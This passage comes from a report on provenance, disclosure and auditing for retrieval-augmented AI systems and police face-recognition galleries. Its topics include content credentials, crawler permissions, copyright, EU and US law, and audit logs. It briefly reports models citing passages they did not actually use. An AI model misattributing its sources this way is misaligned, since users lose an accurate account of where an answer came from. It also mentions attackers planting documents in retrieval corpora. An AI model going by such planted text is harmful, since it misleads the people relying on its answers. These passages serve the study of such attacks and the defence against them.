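which succeeds only if *m*′ is identical to what the holder of the private key signed. A certificate from an organisation that the reader's software trusts links the public key to the council's name. The evidence of origin is therefore only as good as that organisation's checks and the council's care with its key. A thief who copies the key can sign forgeries until the council revokes the certificate, and for longer if readers' software doesn't look for revocations.

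The signature check also fails after harmless changes. Saving a photograph at a lower resolution alters most of its bytes, so the original signature no longer matches even though the picture shows the same scene.

### Content credentials

The main standard for signed records in media comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. A camera, an editing program or an AI image generator writes assertions about the file, such as which device made it or whether AI was involved. It combines them with a hash of the file in a claim, then signs the claim. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls the resulting bundle a manifest and bases trust on the identity of the signer. An editing program can add its own manifest, so the file accumulates a history. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that verification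 can't reveal unrecorded events, so the history has gaps wherever someone used a tool that records nothing.

C2PA also covers text, which matters more for the corpus of a language model. *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text* (Constable and Hadley, 2026) describes a scheme that hides the manifest in plain text by encoding each byte as one of 256 invisible characters. For web pages, the manifest can go in a script element in the page's header, according to Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*.

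A manifest in a script element would probably never reach the model. In *Fetch, Read, Reuse*, Chen, Canini and colleagues (2026) put codes in different parts of web pages and asked AI services from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to report them. All three reported codes in ordinary text, but none reported those inside script elements. The experiment used ordinary data instead of manifests, but the step that cleans a page before the model reads it would presumably discard both. The fetching software would have to verify the manifest before that step and keep the result.

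The standard also has security problems. Golaszewski and colleagues found that an attacker can replace the timestamp on a signed image without detection. Google's Pixel 10 Pro stores a photograph's location in a part of the file that the signature doesn't protect, and when the team inserted a false location, a checking tool displayed it without a warning. A genuine image from a pilot programme run by Arizona's Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed it a year later, although nobody had changed the file. The team thinks most of these problems could be fixed by requiring revocation checks, signatures that cover the whole file and independent audits. Some of the team's suggestions entered the specification in January 2026, but the April version addressed none of the others.

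### Few images have credentials, and platforms remove them

The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (October 2025) reported a test with a video from OpenAI's generator Sora. The file carried Content Credentials that identified it as AI-generated, but all eight platforms removed the credentials. Only YouTube told viewers anything about the video's origin, in a description they had to click to see.

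A later audit gives a better impression of the platforms, but it measured visible labels rather than whether credentials survived. For its March 2026 audit, *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, Indicator posted more than 200 AI-generated images and videos on five platforms and counted how many were labelled. LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67%, YouTube about half, TikTok about a third, and Instagram 15 of 105 images. A platform can read a credential, show a label and then discard the credential, so these figures don't establish how many credentials would remain for a system that later collects the images from the platform.

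Credentials are also rare on the websites that images come from. The IPTC, a standards body for news media, had checked 6,845 images from websites by July 2026 and found a C2PA manifest in 15 (0.22%), according to its *C2PA content credentials*. Thirteen were valid, one image had changed after signing and one certificate had expired. Four of the 15 came from the IPTC's own site. OpenAI had signed six, so a good part of the 15 are probably AI images rather than photographs. A system that accepted only images with valid credentials would have rejected 99.8% of the sample.

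A missing credential is therefore weak evidence of anything. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) argues that software could treat absence as suspicious only if honest publishers attached credentials to everything, including material made without AI. Watermarks might help, because a pattern in the picture itself survives more processing than attached data does. A watermark holds less information, but *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) suggests using it to carry a pointer to the full record. California's AB 853 (California AI Transparency Act) may also help. From 1 January 2027, it bars large platforms from knowingly stripping standard provenance data from uploads, as far as technically feasible, though it doesn't require news sites to create credentials.

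### Keeping the source attached to a passage

A retrieval-augmented system has to preserve the record of each document's source while processing the document for search. When adding a document, the operator can store its address, author, date and hash, along with the result of any signature check. When the software splits the document into passages, it can copy this record to each one and add the passage's position in the original. If it stores the record next to the passage's embedding, a search returns the record with the passage. The program can then exclude passages by source or date before they reach the model, and show the record beside the answer.

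The publisher's signature covers the whole document, so it can't verify a passage on its own once the document is split. The operator can keep the original and confirm that the passage appears in it, or sign each passage separately. *VectorSmuggle* (2026) proposes signing each stored embedding together with a reference to its source text. This would reveal later tampering inside the database, such as replacing a real document with a planted one. But the new signature is the operator's, and it can't correct a mistake made when the document was added.

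Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all offer retrieval tools that report their sources, but none provides cryptographic provenance for the corpus, according to *Beyond Training* (2026). The language model generates the citations in the answers.

Those attributions are sometimes wrong in a way that is hard to notice. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again. If the altered passage gives 1947 as the year a museum opened and the model still answers 1931, the year came from the model's training, even if the model cites the passage. Across the models they tested, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims that could carry a citation were misattributed in this way. In the most cautious version of the test, which they ran on two models, the rates were 4.6% and 8.5%.

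Software that checks whether a cited passage supports a claim did no better than chance at finding cases where the model hadn't used the passage it cited. This is unsurprising, because the passage does support the claim. The error is harmless as long as the passage and the model's memory agree, but it matters when a publisher corrects a page and the model repeats the old figure while citing the new version.

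Few studies have measured whether provenance improves answers. The clearest result is still from the small VersionRAG experiment, where filtering passages by software version made answers much more accurate. Xu and colleagues identified four papers on defences that act mainly on the corpus. Two describe ways to control or prove where evidence came from, and the other two describe ways to trace a bad answer back to the passage responsible. *TrustRAG* (2026), a blockchain design unrelated to the filter of the same name, ranks passages by both relevance and verified credibility.

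Ranking by credibility would have put the council's wrong notice above the swimmer's correct post. Such ranking probably helps on average, since official sources are more often right about their own opening hours, but finding out how much it helps would require tests on real corpora. Provenance is more certain to help defences that count votes among passages, because it can show which passages share a publisher.

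### What robots.txt can express

Most publishers state their permissions in robots.txt, a text file at a fixed address on a website. It lists crawlers by name and the parts of the site each may fetch. A newspaper that wants to appear in ChatGPT's search but not in OpenAI's training data could write:

```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /

User-agent: OAI-SearchBot
Allow: /
```

The newspaper can separate training from retrieval this way only because OpenAI gives the two crawlers different names. It has to know both names, do the same for every other AI company and notice when a new crawler appears. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 64.1% of the robots.txt files in its sample had only catch-all rules, which treat every crawler alike and so can't separate training from retrieval.

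If a company uses one crawler for several purposes, a robots.txt rule can't allow one purpose and block another. *terms.txt* (2026) cites Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, as saying that a small site must choose between allowing AI training and losing discoverability. Robots.txt also controls only whether a crawler fetches a page. Once a search engine has a copy for its index, the file can't stop it from passing that copy to a language model.

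OpenAI has a third fetcher, ChatGPT-User, which requests a page when one is needed to answer a user's question. OpenAI says "robots.txt rules may not apply" because a person starts the request. The robots.txt standard defines rules for crawlers and doesn't mention fetches that a user triggers, so it doesn't settle whether the rules apply to them. Anthropic says its bots respect robots.txt both when they crawl and when a user triggers the fetch.

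OpenAI's position has some force, since nobody expects an ordinary browser to check robots.txt before opening a page. But a browser shows the page only to the person who asked for it. In every completed trial that Chen and colleagues ran through the developer interfaces of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the services kept the page and used it to answer other customers' questions. One person's request therefore added a page to a shared collection, which is much closer to what a crawler does.

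### A separate signal for AI answers

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops technical standards for the internet, has a working group on AI preferences. The group's August 2026 draft, *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026), has two categories. The first, "train-ai", covers using an item to change the parameters of a generative model. The second, "search", covers applications that mainly direct people to the original, with a link and excerpts that help them judge its relevance, but it doesn't cover summaries.

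A publisher could then write "train-ai=n, search=y". That line doesn't cover an AI company retrieving the page and paraphrasing it in an answer. Under the draft's rules, the publisher's preference about that use is "unknown", and the draft doesn't specify what a company should do in that case. It also contains no means of enforcement.

The gap is deliberate, at least for now. The group had discussed categories for inference and "AI output", but the editors had removed these contentious terms while they waited for concrete proposals, according to minutes of an IETF meeting in March 2026. Laurent Le Meur of the publishing-technology organisation EDRLab wondered why the group spent so much time on search and left aside the more important term, for grounding an answer in specific content. In May, Le Meur (2026) added his own proposal on retrieval. The group had already moved its deadline from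 August 2025 to August 2026, and the August draft still carried a notice that it did not reflect consensus.

In September 2025, Cloudflare introduced its own vocabulary, called content signals, which publishers add to robots.txt. Besides "search" and "ai-train", it includes the missing category, "ai-input", which covers content given to a model when it answers, including through retrieval. Cloudflare allowed search, refused training and left "ai-input" unset for customers who let it manage the file. Compliance with these signals is also voluntary, so the more precise wording mainly removes the excuse of not knowing what the publisher wanted.

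### Do AI crawlers comply?

Crawlers comply less with robots.txt as its rules get stricter. *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives* (2025) tested three versions of the file and scored crawlers' compliance from 0 to 1. AI search crawlers scored 0.90 when the file set a 30-second delay between requests, 0.67 when it limited them to certain pages and 0.35 when it closed the site to them. The 0.90 may overstate compliance, because a crawler that visits rarely will keep the delay without reading the file. An earlier study, cited in *Web Crawler Restrictions*, found that the AI crawlers of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Common Crawl respected the file, so compliance seems to depend a good deal on which crawler is visiting and why.

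Chen and colleagues looked at fetches made to answer a question between September and November 2026. Anthropic's fetcher had requested robots.txt within the hour before 99.9% of its page requests. OpenAI's never requested it, which shows that it loads pages without checking for a ban. The team saw no request that it could attribute to xAI, but it could easily have missed one, because xAI's fetcher presents itself as an ordinary browser. The test sites allowed every crawler, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone broke a ban.

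Publishers can go further and block a fetcher at the server if they can recognise it. xAI sent a median of six requests per question, and its requests came from 7,774 addresses in more than a thousand networks. A site can't block that traffic by name or address without also blocking human readers. If each fetcher signed its requests cryptographically, a site could apply its rules to the right company.

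A publisher also has little control over a copy after an AI service fetches it. When the researchers changed a test page, OpenAI's service began to give updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's gave outdated ones for a day or more. Web pages can specify how long others may reuse a copy, but the services largely ignored this instruction. In mid-October Anthropic began to honour the strictest version, "no-store", on the test sites, though not consistently on a public one.

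Shared copies also complicate payment. Suppose a publisher charges one cent per fetch and 500 people ask about the same article within half an hour. If the service reuses one copy for all of them, the publisher earns one cent instead of five dollars, and the publisher's server log records only one visit.

### The copyright dispute over retrieval

The US Copyright Office treated retrieval separately from training in its report on generative AI, released in a pre-publication version in May 2025. American law permits some copying without permission as fair use, and one important factor is whether the use is transformative, meaning that it serves a new purpose. The Office thought that training on a large and varied dataset will often be transformative, because it converts a mass of works into a statistical model (Mishcon de Reya's *US Copyright Office report part 3 generative AI training*). Retrieval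 uses particular works to improve a particular answer, and the Office thought it less likely to be transformative where the purpose is to summarise or abridge those works (Sidley's *Generative AI Meets Copyright Scrutiny*).

An AI company could win every lawsuit over training and still lose over retrieval. The US Copyright Office also lists copying during retrieval among the acts that may infringe copyright, according to Jenner & Block's *US Copyright Office Releases “Pre-Publication Version” of Report on Copyright Issues*. The Office's report doesn't bind courts, though they may find it persuasive.

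Publishers argue that AI answers replace the visits that fund their articles. The best-known evidence comes from the Pew Research Center, which recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. People clicked an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and in 15% when none did. They clicked a source cited in the summary in only 1% of visits where one appeared. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference, and summaries may appear more often for simple questions that need no click. But at a 1% click rate, it's hard to argue that citations send publishers much traffic.

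AI search companies reply that copyright protects an author's expression but not the facts, so a system may read an article and report what happened in its own words. They also compare themselves to search engines, which American courts have often protected when they copy whole pages to build an index. The comparison is strongest for a short answer with a prominent link and weakest for a summary so detailed that readers have no reason to open the article. Much therefore depends on the length and wording of the output, which an operator can control.

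Early rulings and investigations have allowed the publishers' case to proceed without deciding it. In November 2025 a federal judge in New York refused to dismiss claims by a group of publishers against the AI company Cohere, whose system retrieves articles to answer questions. The judge found it plausible that Cohere's summaries were close enough to the originals to infringe copyright. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google used publishers' content for AI answers without paying them fairly, and whether publishers could refuse only by giving up their place in search results. In January 2026 Britain's competition authority proposed requiring Google to let publishers opt out of AI summaries. The competition cases bear directly on the problem of the single crawler, because permission means little when a site would lose most of its readers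 by refusing.

### If systems could retrieve only licensed or signed sources

A licensing rule would require AI companies to pay some publishers for work the companies now use for free. The largest publishers would gain the most, because negotiating a contract costs roughly the same for a newspaper with a million articles as for a blog with a hundred, and an AI company has little reason to negotiate with the blog. Collective licences, in which one body negotiates for thousands of small sites, could reduce the disadvantage to small publishers. The richest AI companies would also gain, since they can afford licences that new competitors can't.

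Users would get answers from a narrower range of sources, much as they would with an approved source list. The swimmer's post would disappear from answers, along with sites whose owners have no licence deal and have never heard of C2PA. A signing rule is easier to satisfy than a licensing rule because a publisher can sign without anyone's agreement, but someone still has to install the software, protect the key and renew the certificate.

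A signing rule would not exclude propagandists such as the Pravda network, which could put valid signatures on all of its articles. The network would also benefit from a rule based only on robots.txt. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (2025) compared the robots.txt files of reputable news sites and misinformation sites, and found that about 60% of the reputable sites excluded at least one AI crawler, against about 9% of the misinformation sites. A crawler that obeys every file will therefore collect a worse selection of news than one that ignores them, unless its owner pays the reputable sites for access. Chatbots do worse where reliable pages are scarce, so obeying every refusal could make their answers less accurate, even though it treats publishers more fairly.

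Rules that admit only signed sources, like approved source lists, suit narrow subjects on which one issuer has authority, such as drug doses, which a medicines regulator covers in its leaflets. For general questions, an operator would do better to search both signed and unsigned sources, record which are signed and show this to the user.

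## What must operators disclose about the collections their systems search?

Operators have to tell the public very little about these collections. They must disclose more to regulators, to people whose data they hold and to criminal defendants. The clearest rule is in the EU's AI Act, which from December 2027 will require the logs of a police face recognition system to record which database it searched. No equivalent rule explicitly covers the documents that a language model retrieves. In New Jersey, a 2026 ruling entitles most defendants to learn which face recognition database police searched and how they searched it.

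### The EU's rule for face searches

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to log events automatically. Paragraph 3, which the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* reproduces, sets minimum logging requirements for remote biometric identification, such as searching a gallery for a face from a security camera. The logs must record when each use began and ended, "the reference database against which input data has been checked", any input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

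Suppose a police force searches its custody photographs in March 2028, gets a match, and deletes 2,000 photographs the following week. If the force logged only the name "custody images", an inspector couldn't reconstruct which photographs the software searched. A version number or a fingerprint of the gallery would solve this, but the paragraph doesn't require either, nor does it require the log to include the gallery's size, the threshold or the list of candidates. Another paragraph calls for logs that help to identify risks, and aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the act, links that paragraph to giving datasets unique identifiers. A regulator could insist on such identifiers, but a force that logs only a name can argue that it has met the stated minimum.

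Neither the public nor the person matched has a right to see the logs under Article 12. The supplier and the police force must each keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period. The supplier has to show them to an authority that gives reasons for its request. For searches after the event, police must also document each use in the case file. The data protection authority and the market surveillance authority, which enforces the act, can ask to see that record without its sensitive operational details.

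The "digital omnibus" postponed these duties, among others, to December 2027. The amending law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also explains the exemption for older products. If a supplier sold one unit before the deadline, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A force could therefore buy such a product in 2028 and run it without the new log. Adding ten million photographs to the gallery would probably not count as a change of design, even though it could greatly increase false matches. Under the act's original text, systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

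### Does the AI Act cover a language model's documents?

Most chatbots are not high-risk systems, so the act's strictest duties don't apply to them. But suppose a city's benefits office uses a retrieval-augmented assistant to assess who qualifies for support, which the act lists as a high-risk use. The assistant searches the office's own guidance, and someone forgets to remove last year's income limit from it. The assistant then recommends refusing people who qualify.

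The act arguably has no category for this guidance. Article 10 sets quality standards for training, validation and testing data, and the amended wording in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) keeps those three terms, none of which covers the guidance. Article 15, on security, names inputs designed to make a model err and attacks that manipulate training data. A planted document is not training data, and the attacker doesn't submit it as a question. Article 53 requires suppliers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of the content they used for training.

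The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) expressly excludes from that summary data that a model uses in operation, "e.g. through retrieval augmented generation", unless the model learns from it. The Commission acknowledges in a footnote that the influence of such data on outputs "may be significant" and that it may matter to people who want to exercise their rights. Suppliers may disclose it voluntarily. A practical reason for the exclusion is that a supplier can't summarise the files that thousands of customers connect to its model. That reason is much weaker when the supplier also runs the search index.

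The opposing argument is that the act's existing terms already cover the guidance. The act defines input data as data that a system receives or acquires and "on the basis of which the system produces an output". A retrieved passage fits this definition well, and the Commission's notice calls retrieved material "other input data". Article 26 requires an organisation that controls a high-risk system's input data to ensure that the data is relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose, so on this reading the benefits office would have to remove the old income limit. Article 15 also begins with a general duty to resist attempts by outsiders to alter a system's outputs, and the attacks it names are only examples.

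The weak point of this argument is the wording of Article 12, which distinguishes the "reference database" from the "input data" that the system checks against it. That suggests the act does not count a searched collection as input. A retrieved passage is arguably different from a gallery photograph, because the passage enters the model's prompt while the photograph stays in the gallery. But this applies only to the passages that the assistant retrieved. If it retrieves five passages out of 20,000, the other 19,995 are hard to describe as data on the basis of which it answered, and a regulator who wants to know why it missed an exception needs to look at those.

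The argument for coverage therefore seems stronger for the quality and security of what the model reads than for the collection as a whole. Courts have not been able to settle this because the duties for high-risk systems do not yet apply. Even the broad reading would not require the office to publish anything about its collection. A refused applicant could ask for an explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. That explanation might reveal the old limit, but the act gives her no right to see the guidance. Legislators could close part of the gap by extending the logging rule for reference databases to every high-risk system that retrieves documents.

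### What people can learn under data protection law

The GDPR applies whenever a collection contains personal data, however the AI Act classifies it. An organisation normally has to tell people that it is using their data and for what purpose, even if it obtained the data from someone else. Anyone can also ask an organisation whether it holds data about them, get a copy of the data and find out where it came from.

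In its guidance on RAG, the Datenschutzkonferenz considers these rights to cover the reference documents and the vector database, as well as the prompt and the output. It considers access, correction and deletion generally feasible for all of these, but says the problem remains largely unsolved for the language model itself. A person can therefore learn more about what an assistant searches than about what its model learned in training. The German authorities also say that, when selecting documents, operators should consider their duty to inform people and avoid unknown or untrustworthy sources. They expect that adding a web search will regularly fail their standard, because operators must check that outside sources are lawful to use, suitable and correct.

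Answering an access request takes more than a search for the person's name. Suppose a company splits a personnel file into passages, and the first contains an employee's name while the second reads "she has missed three deadlines". A search of the passages for her name would miss the criticism, although the assistant could still retrieve it. The company would have to search the original files or keep a record of which file each passage came from. Access to the corpus can't address another risk. The Datenschutzkonferenz warns that a model may combine retrieved personal data with data it learned in training, and that the answer may not show this.

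The right of access covers only the applicant's own data. A woman can find out whether a company's assistant searches a complaint about her, but not which policies it searches or how many other people's files the collection contains. For police galleries, EU law lets member states restrict this right where an answer would obstruct an investigation. The applicant can then ask the data protection authority to check on her behalf.

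### What US state laws require

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. It defines training to include testing, validation and fine-tuning but doesn't mention documents that a system retrieves, so it leaves much the same gap as the EU's public summary. California's general privacy law lets residents ask large businesses what personal information they hold. It doesn't cover government agencies or most publicly available information, so residents couldn't use it to find out whether a police gallery includes their picture.

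Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get people's consent and inform them in writing before collecting their biometric data, and to publish how long they keep it. The act exempts government agencies. A Washington State law requires agencies to tell defendants before trial that face recognition was used on them, but doesn't require any details about the gallery.

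### What defendants have obtained

In November 2019 a gunman robbed a shop in West New York, New Jersey. A state intelligence centre searched for his face using a still from security footage and found no match, but offered to try again with a better image. Detectives instead sent the footage to the New York Police Department, where a detective selected a still, searched the department's databases and identified Francisco Arteaga as a "possible match". Two witnesses then picked Arteaga from photo lineups.

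Prosecutors gave Arteaga the search report, the images that police had compared, the ten highest-ranked candidates with their scores, and a few handwritten notes. Many of the results had two candidate lists for the same probe, which suggested that police had used more than one database or more than one program, but the lists did not show which. Arteaga had asked for 13 items, including the answers to eight questions about the database: how many photographs it held, how police obtained them, how long they kept them, how often they purged the database, how a person could get removed, who had access, how police maintained it, and what its privacy policy was.

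The trial judge refused to order more disclosure because she thought the software had only supplied a photograph for the lineup, and the witnesses had made the identification. In June 2023, the state's Appellate Division reversed her decision in *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) and ordered the state to produce the outstanding items, including the software's source code. The appeal judges reasoned that if the search had produced the wrong man, the witnesses had no correct photograph to choose. They also held that the state had to obtain the information from New York, rather than leave Arteaga to subpoena it. But they did not exclude the witnesses' identifications.

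Three years later the New Jersey Supreme Court, in *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), refused to use the 13 items as a checklist for every case. Police investigating a fatal shooting in Jersey City had searched for a face from an Instagram profile, and an officer's report recorded a "positive match" for Tybear Miles. The state handed over four pages, which appeared to come from two searches. Miles ranked eighth of ten candidates in one search, while five different pictures of him took the first five places in the other.

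The second list could have come from a gallery with five pictures of Miles, but not from one with a single picture. But the searches may also have used different software or differently edited probes, and the four pages did not show whether they had. The state police found no record of a request in the case, and the state's public defender told the court it was very unclear where the results had come from.

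The court unanimously ordered the state to identify the operator and the tools, including the software, its version and the database, and to disclose how police had used the tools. The disclosure must include the original probe image, any edited copies and the photographs that matched. The state had argued that the search was only an investigative tool and that it would not use the result at trial. The court held that Miles, the defendant, could still use the information to challenge the investigation, question the identifications and point to other suspects. It expects defendants to need this basic information in most cases. To obtain source code or other proprietary information, a defendant must first show a specific need for it.

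The ruling leaves open how much the state must reveal about the database. The court required "information as to the database," but its list of items the state should produce did not mention the eight questions from Arteaga's request. A prosecutor might therefore give the database's name and withhold its size. Gary Wells, a psychologist who studies eyewitness identification, explained to the court that if Miles had never been arrested in New York or New Jersey, his photograph would not be in the database and the search could not have found him, even if he was the man in the profile picture.

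The ACLU of New Jersey described the decision as one of the first of its kind by a state's highest court, so defendants elsewhere often have less to rely on. Such a right also depends on the defendant learning that a search took place and on police keeping the records. Arteaga won his appeal three and a half years after the robbery. Under a six-month minimum like the one in the EU's act, police could have deleted the search logs three years before that.

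### Four levels of disclosure

An operator can disclose that a collection exists, where its items come from, which version the system searched, or which items led to a particular output. Different people need different kinds of information.

| What the operator discloses | Example | Who needs it most |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | "Our officers search a gallery of arrest photographs" | Anyone a search could affect |
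| Sources and selection rules | "Arrests in two states, deleted after an acquittal" | People who may be in the collection, publishers, regulators |
| Version and size | "The copy of 3 March, with 412,000 photographs" | Testers, auditors, defence experts |
| Items behind one output | The candidate list, or the passages retrieved | The person affected, the user checking an answer |

Disclosing that a collection exists is the least burdensome disclosure for an operator, and people need to know this before they can ask for anything else. Someone can't send an access request to an organisation if they don't know it has a gallery.

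A collection's sources and selection rules show who bears the risk of a false match and whether the operator had the right to collect the material. The Commission's template for training data suggests that a summary can be useful without listing every item. For scraped content, a supplier has to describe its crawlers, the period of collection and the main types of source, and name the top 10% of internet domains by the amount of content taken. Smaller companies may name the top 5% or 1,000 domains. The supplier does not have to give the exact mix of sources. A company that runs a search index for a chatbot could publish the same kind of summary, so that publishers would know whether the index draws on their sites.

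An expert can hardly assess a search without knowing which version of the collection it used, though most members of the public have little use for a version number. A larger gallery usually produces more false matches, so a defence expert who knows the software's false match rate but not the gallery's size can't tell whether a false match was unlikely or almost certain. The version matters equally for documents, because the benefits office may have corrected its income limit by the time a refused applicant complains.

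### What citations leave out

A citation in an AI answer discloses a few items behind that answer and hardly anything about the rest of the collection. Suppose the benefits assistant searches 20,000 passages, retrieves five, and cites two when it refuses an applicant. Suppose the office has also excluded a whole folder of court rulings from the search. The applicant sees the two cited passages and has no way to know about the other passages or the excluded folder.

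Material the retriever misses can reverse the answer. If the guidance has an exception for carers in an annex, the annex may not resemble the question closely enough for the retriever to find it. The refusal would then be wrong even though both citations were accurate. The Datenschutzkonferenz similarly notes that source lists can make the model's input traceable but do not explain how the model produced its answer.

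A candidate list has the same limitation. It shows the most similar people in the gallery but doesn't show who is missing. To make omissions visible, an operator would have to record the collection's version, the query, any filters and all the passages retrieved, including those the answer didn't cite. An applicant's lawyer could then check whether the annex was in the collection and whether the assistant retrieved it. Most users will never need such a record, so the operator could keep it for disputes and show only the citations by default.

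### Reasons for secrecy

Police have a strong reason to keep the names on a watchlist secret during an investigation, since a suspect who learns he is on it may flee or destroy evidence. That reason weakens once police have charged him. It hardly applies to a general description of the gallery, because criminals already know that police search arrest photographs.

Operators also worry that disclosure would help attackers, since a company that names the wiki folder its assistant searches shows them where to plant a false document. But keeping the contents secret is a weak defence, because the attackers in the PoisonedRAG experiments succeeded without being able to read the corpus. Restricting who can edit the folder would protect the company better. Disclosing every retrieved passage to every user is riskier, because some passages may contain confidential material.

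Trade secrets are a better reason to withhold source code than to withhold facts about a gallery. In New Jersey's courts, anyone who wants to keep information from a defendant must first show that it is confidential or proprietary, and a judge can then limit who sees it with a protective order. The size of a gallery is rarely much of a secret. Clearview AI, for example, advertises the size of its own. A trade secret claim can be more plausible for a document corpus, since competitors might learn from a list of licensed sources how a company built its product. The Commission's template therefore requires less detail about licensed and private datasets than about public ones.

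The privacy of the people listed conflicts most directly with a defendant's interests. Seven people ranked above Miles in one of the searches, and his lawyer may want to investigate them as possible suspects, though most or all of them may only resemble the man in the Instagram photograph. A court can give their pictures to the defence and forbid anyone to publish them, but the lawyer could still suspect them. This conflict arises only over individual entries, because the number of photographs in a gallery and the rules for adding them don't identify anyone.

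## How can an outsider audit a collection that keeps changing?

An outsider can audit a changing collection if the operator records which version each search used and gives the auditor some access to the contents. If the operator also publishes a short code computed from the collection, it can later prove that an item was there while keeping the collection secret. Random sampling finds common faults, such as photographs kept too long, but will almost certainly miss a few planted documents among millions. Auditors have to look for planted documents in the results that searches return.

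### Why a test of the model is not enough

NIST tests face recognition algorithms on its own galleries, so its error rates don't measure how often searches of a police force's gallery go wrong. The number of false matches depends partly on who is in that gallery and whom police search for, and only the police force knows both.

Changing the watchlist can change the error rate tenfold. Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police trial* gives figures for one algorithm with two watchlists. With 18,000 images, it raised one false alert in 5,700, and with 1,800 images, one in 57,000. (The figures fit the formula for separate comparisons exactly, so someone may have calculated one from the other.)

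A test on good photographs also can't show that the operator's own are bad. A Scottish review found that Police Scotland's custody images were compressed and of poor quality, according to Futurescot's *Poor quality custody images risks facial recognition technology in Scotland*. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner warned that trying to reverse the compression could make the images less reliable.

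A retrieval-augmented system's score also depends on its corpus. Suppose a benefits office's assistant answers 190 of 200 test questions correctly in January. In April, the office adds the new year's guidance but forgets to remove the old. The 95% score no longer describes the assistant, even though the language model is the same. Repeating the 200 questions after each change is easy, but someone also has to update the expected answers.

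### What a log must contain

To check a particular result, an auditor has to be able to repeat the search. That requires more than the name of the database, which is roughly all the EU's logging rule requires systems to record.

| Record | Face search | Document search |
|---|---|---|
| Collection and version | Custody images, copy of 3 March, 412,000 photographs | Benefits guidance, copy of 3 March, 20,000 passages |
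| Software | Matcher and its version | Embedding model, language model and their versions |
| Query | Original probe and any edited copy | Question and any searches the system wrote itself |
| Settings | Threshold, number of candidates, filters | *k*, filters, user's permissions |
| Items returned | Every candidate with its score | Every passage with its score, cited or not |
| Human decision | Which candidate the examiner chose, and why | Whether the official followed the answer |

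The auditor can then load the stored version, run the query again and compare the results. A different top candidate needs an explanation, but small differences near the bottom of the list don't prove tampering, because some fast search methods use randomness when building an index.

An auditor can learn little about errors from even a complete count of searches without a record of what the human examiner decided. CaraComp (2026), a company that sells face comparison software, citing a police inspection, reports that British forces ran 291,341 searches of stored images in the year to March 2026, and that 74% of them, about 216,000, returned at least one possible match. The figure doesn't show whether those matches were the right person or a stranger. An auditor could estimate the error rate if forces recorded which candidate the examiner accepted and what the investigation later established.

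An auditor also can't always tell from a system's name which collection it searched. The Metropolitan Police describes a system that compares a probe with both an "Image Reference Library" and an "Unresolved Crime Cache", which presumably contains faces from unsolved cases. A candidate from the library may come with a name, but one from the cache may only link two crimes.

The British government's published log of live face recognition at the port of Holyhead, *Live facial recognition deployment in November 2025*, gives the watchlist size, the threshold, and the numbers of alerts and faces scanned. From 10 to 12 November, one camera scanned 2,038 faces against a watchlist of 1,942 at a threshold of 0.64 and raised no alerts. By 27 November the watchlist had grown to 4,867. The log doesn't record the watchlist's version or contents, so readers can see that it more than doubled but not who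 was added. The absence of false alerts is also weak evidence that they are rare, because the true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 680 if the faces were a random sample.

### Test queries

Auditors who can't see a collection can still learn about it by submitting queries whose answers they already know. If volunteers who have never been arrested let police search for their faces in a gallery of arrest photographs, every match is false. A thousand searches without a match would suggest a false positive identification rate below about 0.3%. For that estimate to apply to real searches, the volunteers would have to resemble the people police usually search for, and their photographs would have to be as poor as those police submit.

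Police could also search for people whose photographs they have agreed to delete. A correct match would show that the deletion failed. If there is no match, the search no longer returns the photograph, but the data could still be on disk.

With a company's permission, an auditor can add a harmless document to its corpus, such as a note that the invented "Room 12B" has a blue door. The auditor then asks the assistant about the door at intervals to find out how soon the note becomes searchable and whether it stays searchable after it is deleted. If only the sales team may read the note but the assistant reveals the colour to someone in finance, the permissions don't work. The auditor should keep the queries secret and vary them, because an operator who recognises them can prepare for them.

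An auditor can detect changes in a collection by repeating queries over time, but a language model may give different answers even when nothing has changed. The auditor therefore has to ask each question several times on each occasion. Suppose an assistant gives a false answer 2 times out of 20 in March and 9 times out of 20 in April. If its error rate had not changed, a difference at least this large would occur about 3% of the time. The supplier may also have changed the model, so the auditor needs to know which version was running each time before attributing the difference to the collection.

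### Proving what a collection contained

An operator can publish a single hash of the whole collection, which commits the operator to that snapshot without revealing its contents. If the hash is the root of a tree of hashes, the operator can later prove that one item was present without revealing the others.

Take a gallery with four photographs, *A*, *B*, *C* and *D*. Write *H* for a cryptographic hash and ∥ for joining two pieces of data. The operator first hashes each photograph, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair:

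$$h_{AB}=H(H(A)\,\|\,H(B)),\qquad h_{CD}=H(H(C)\,\|\,H(D))$$

Finally, it hashes the two results together to get the root:

$$R=H(h_{AB}\,\|\,h_{CD})$$

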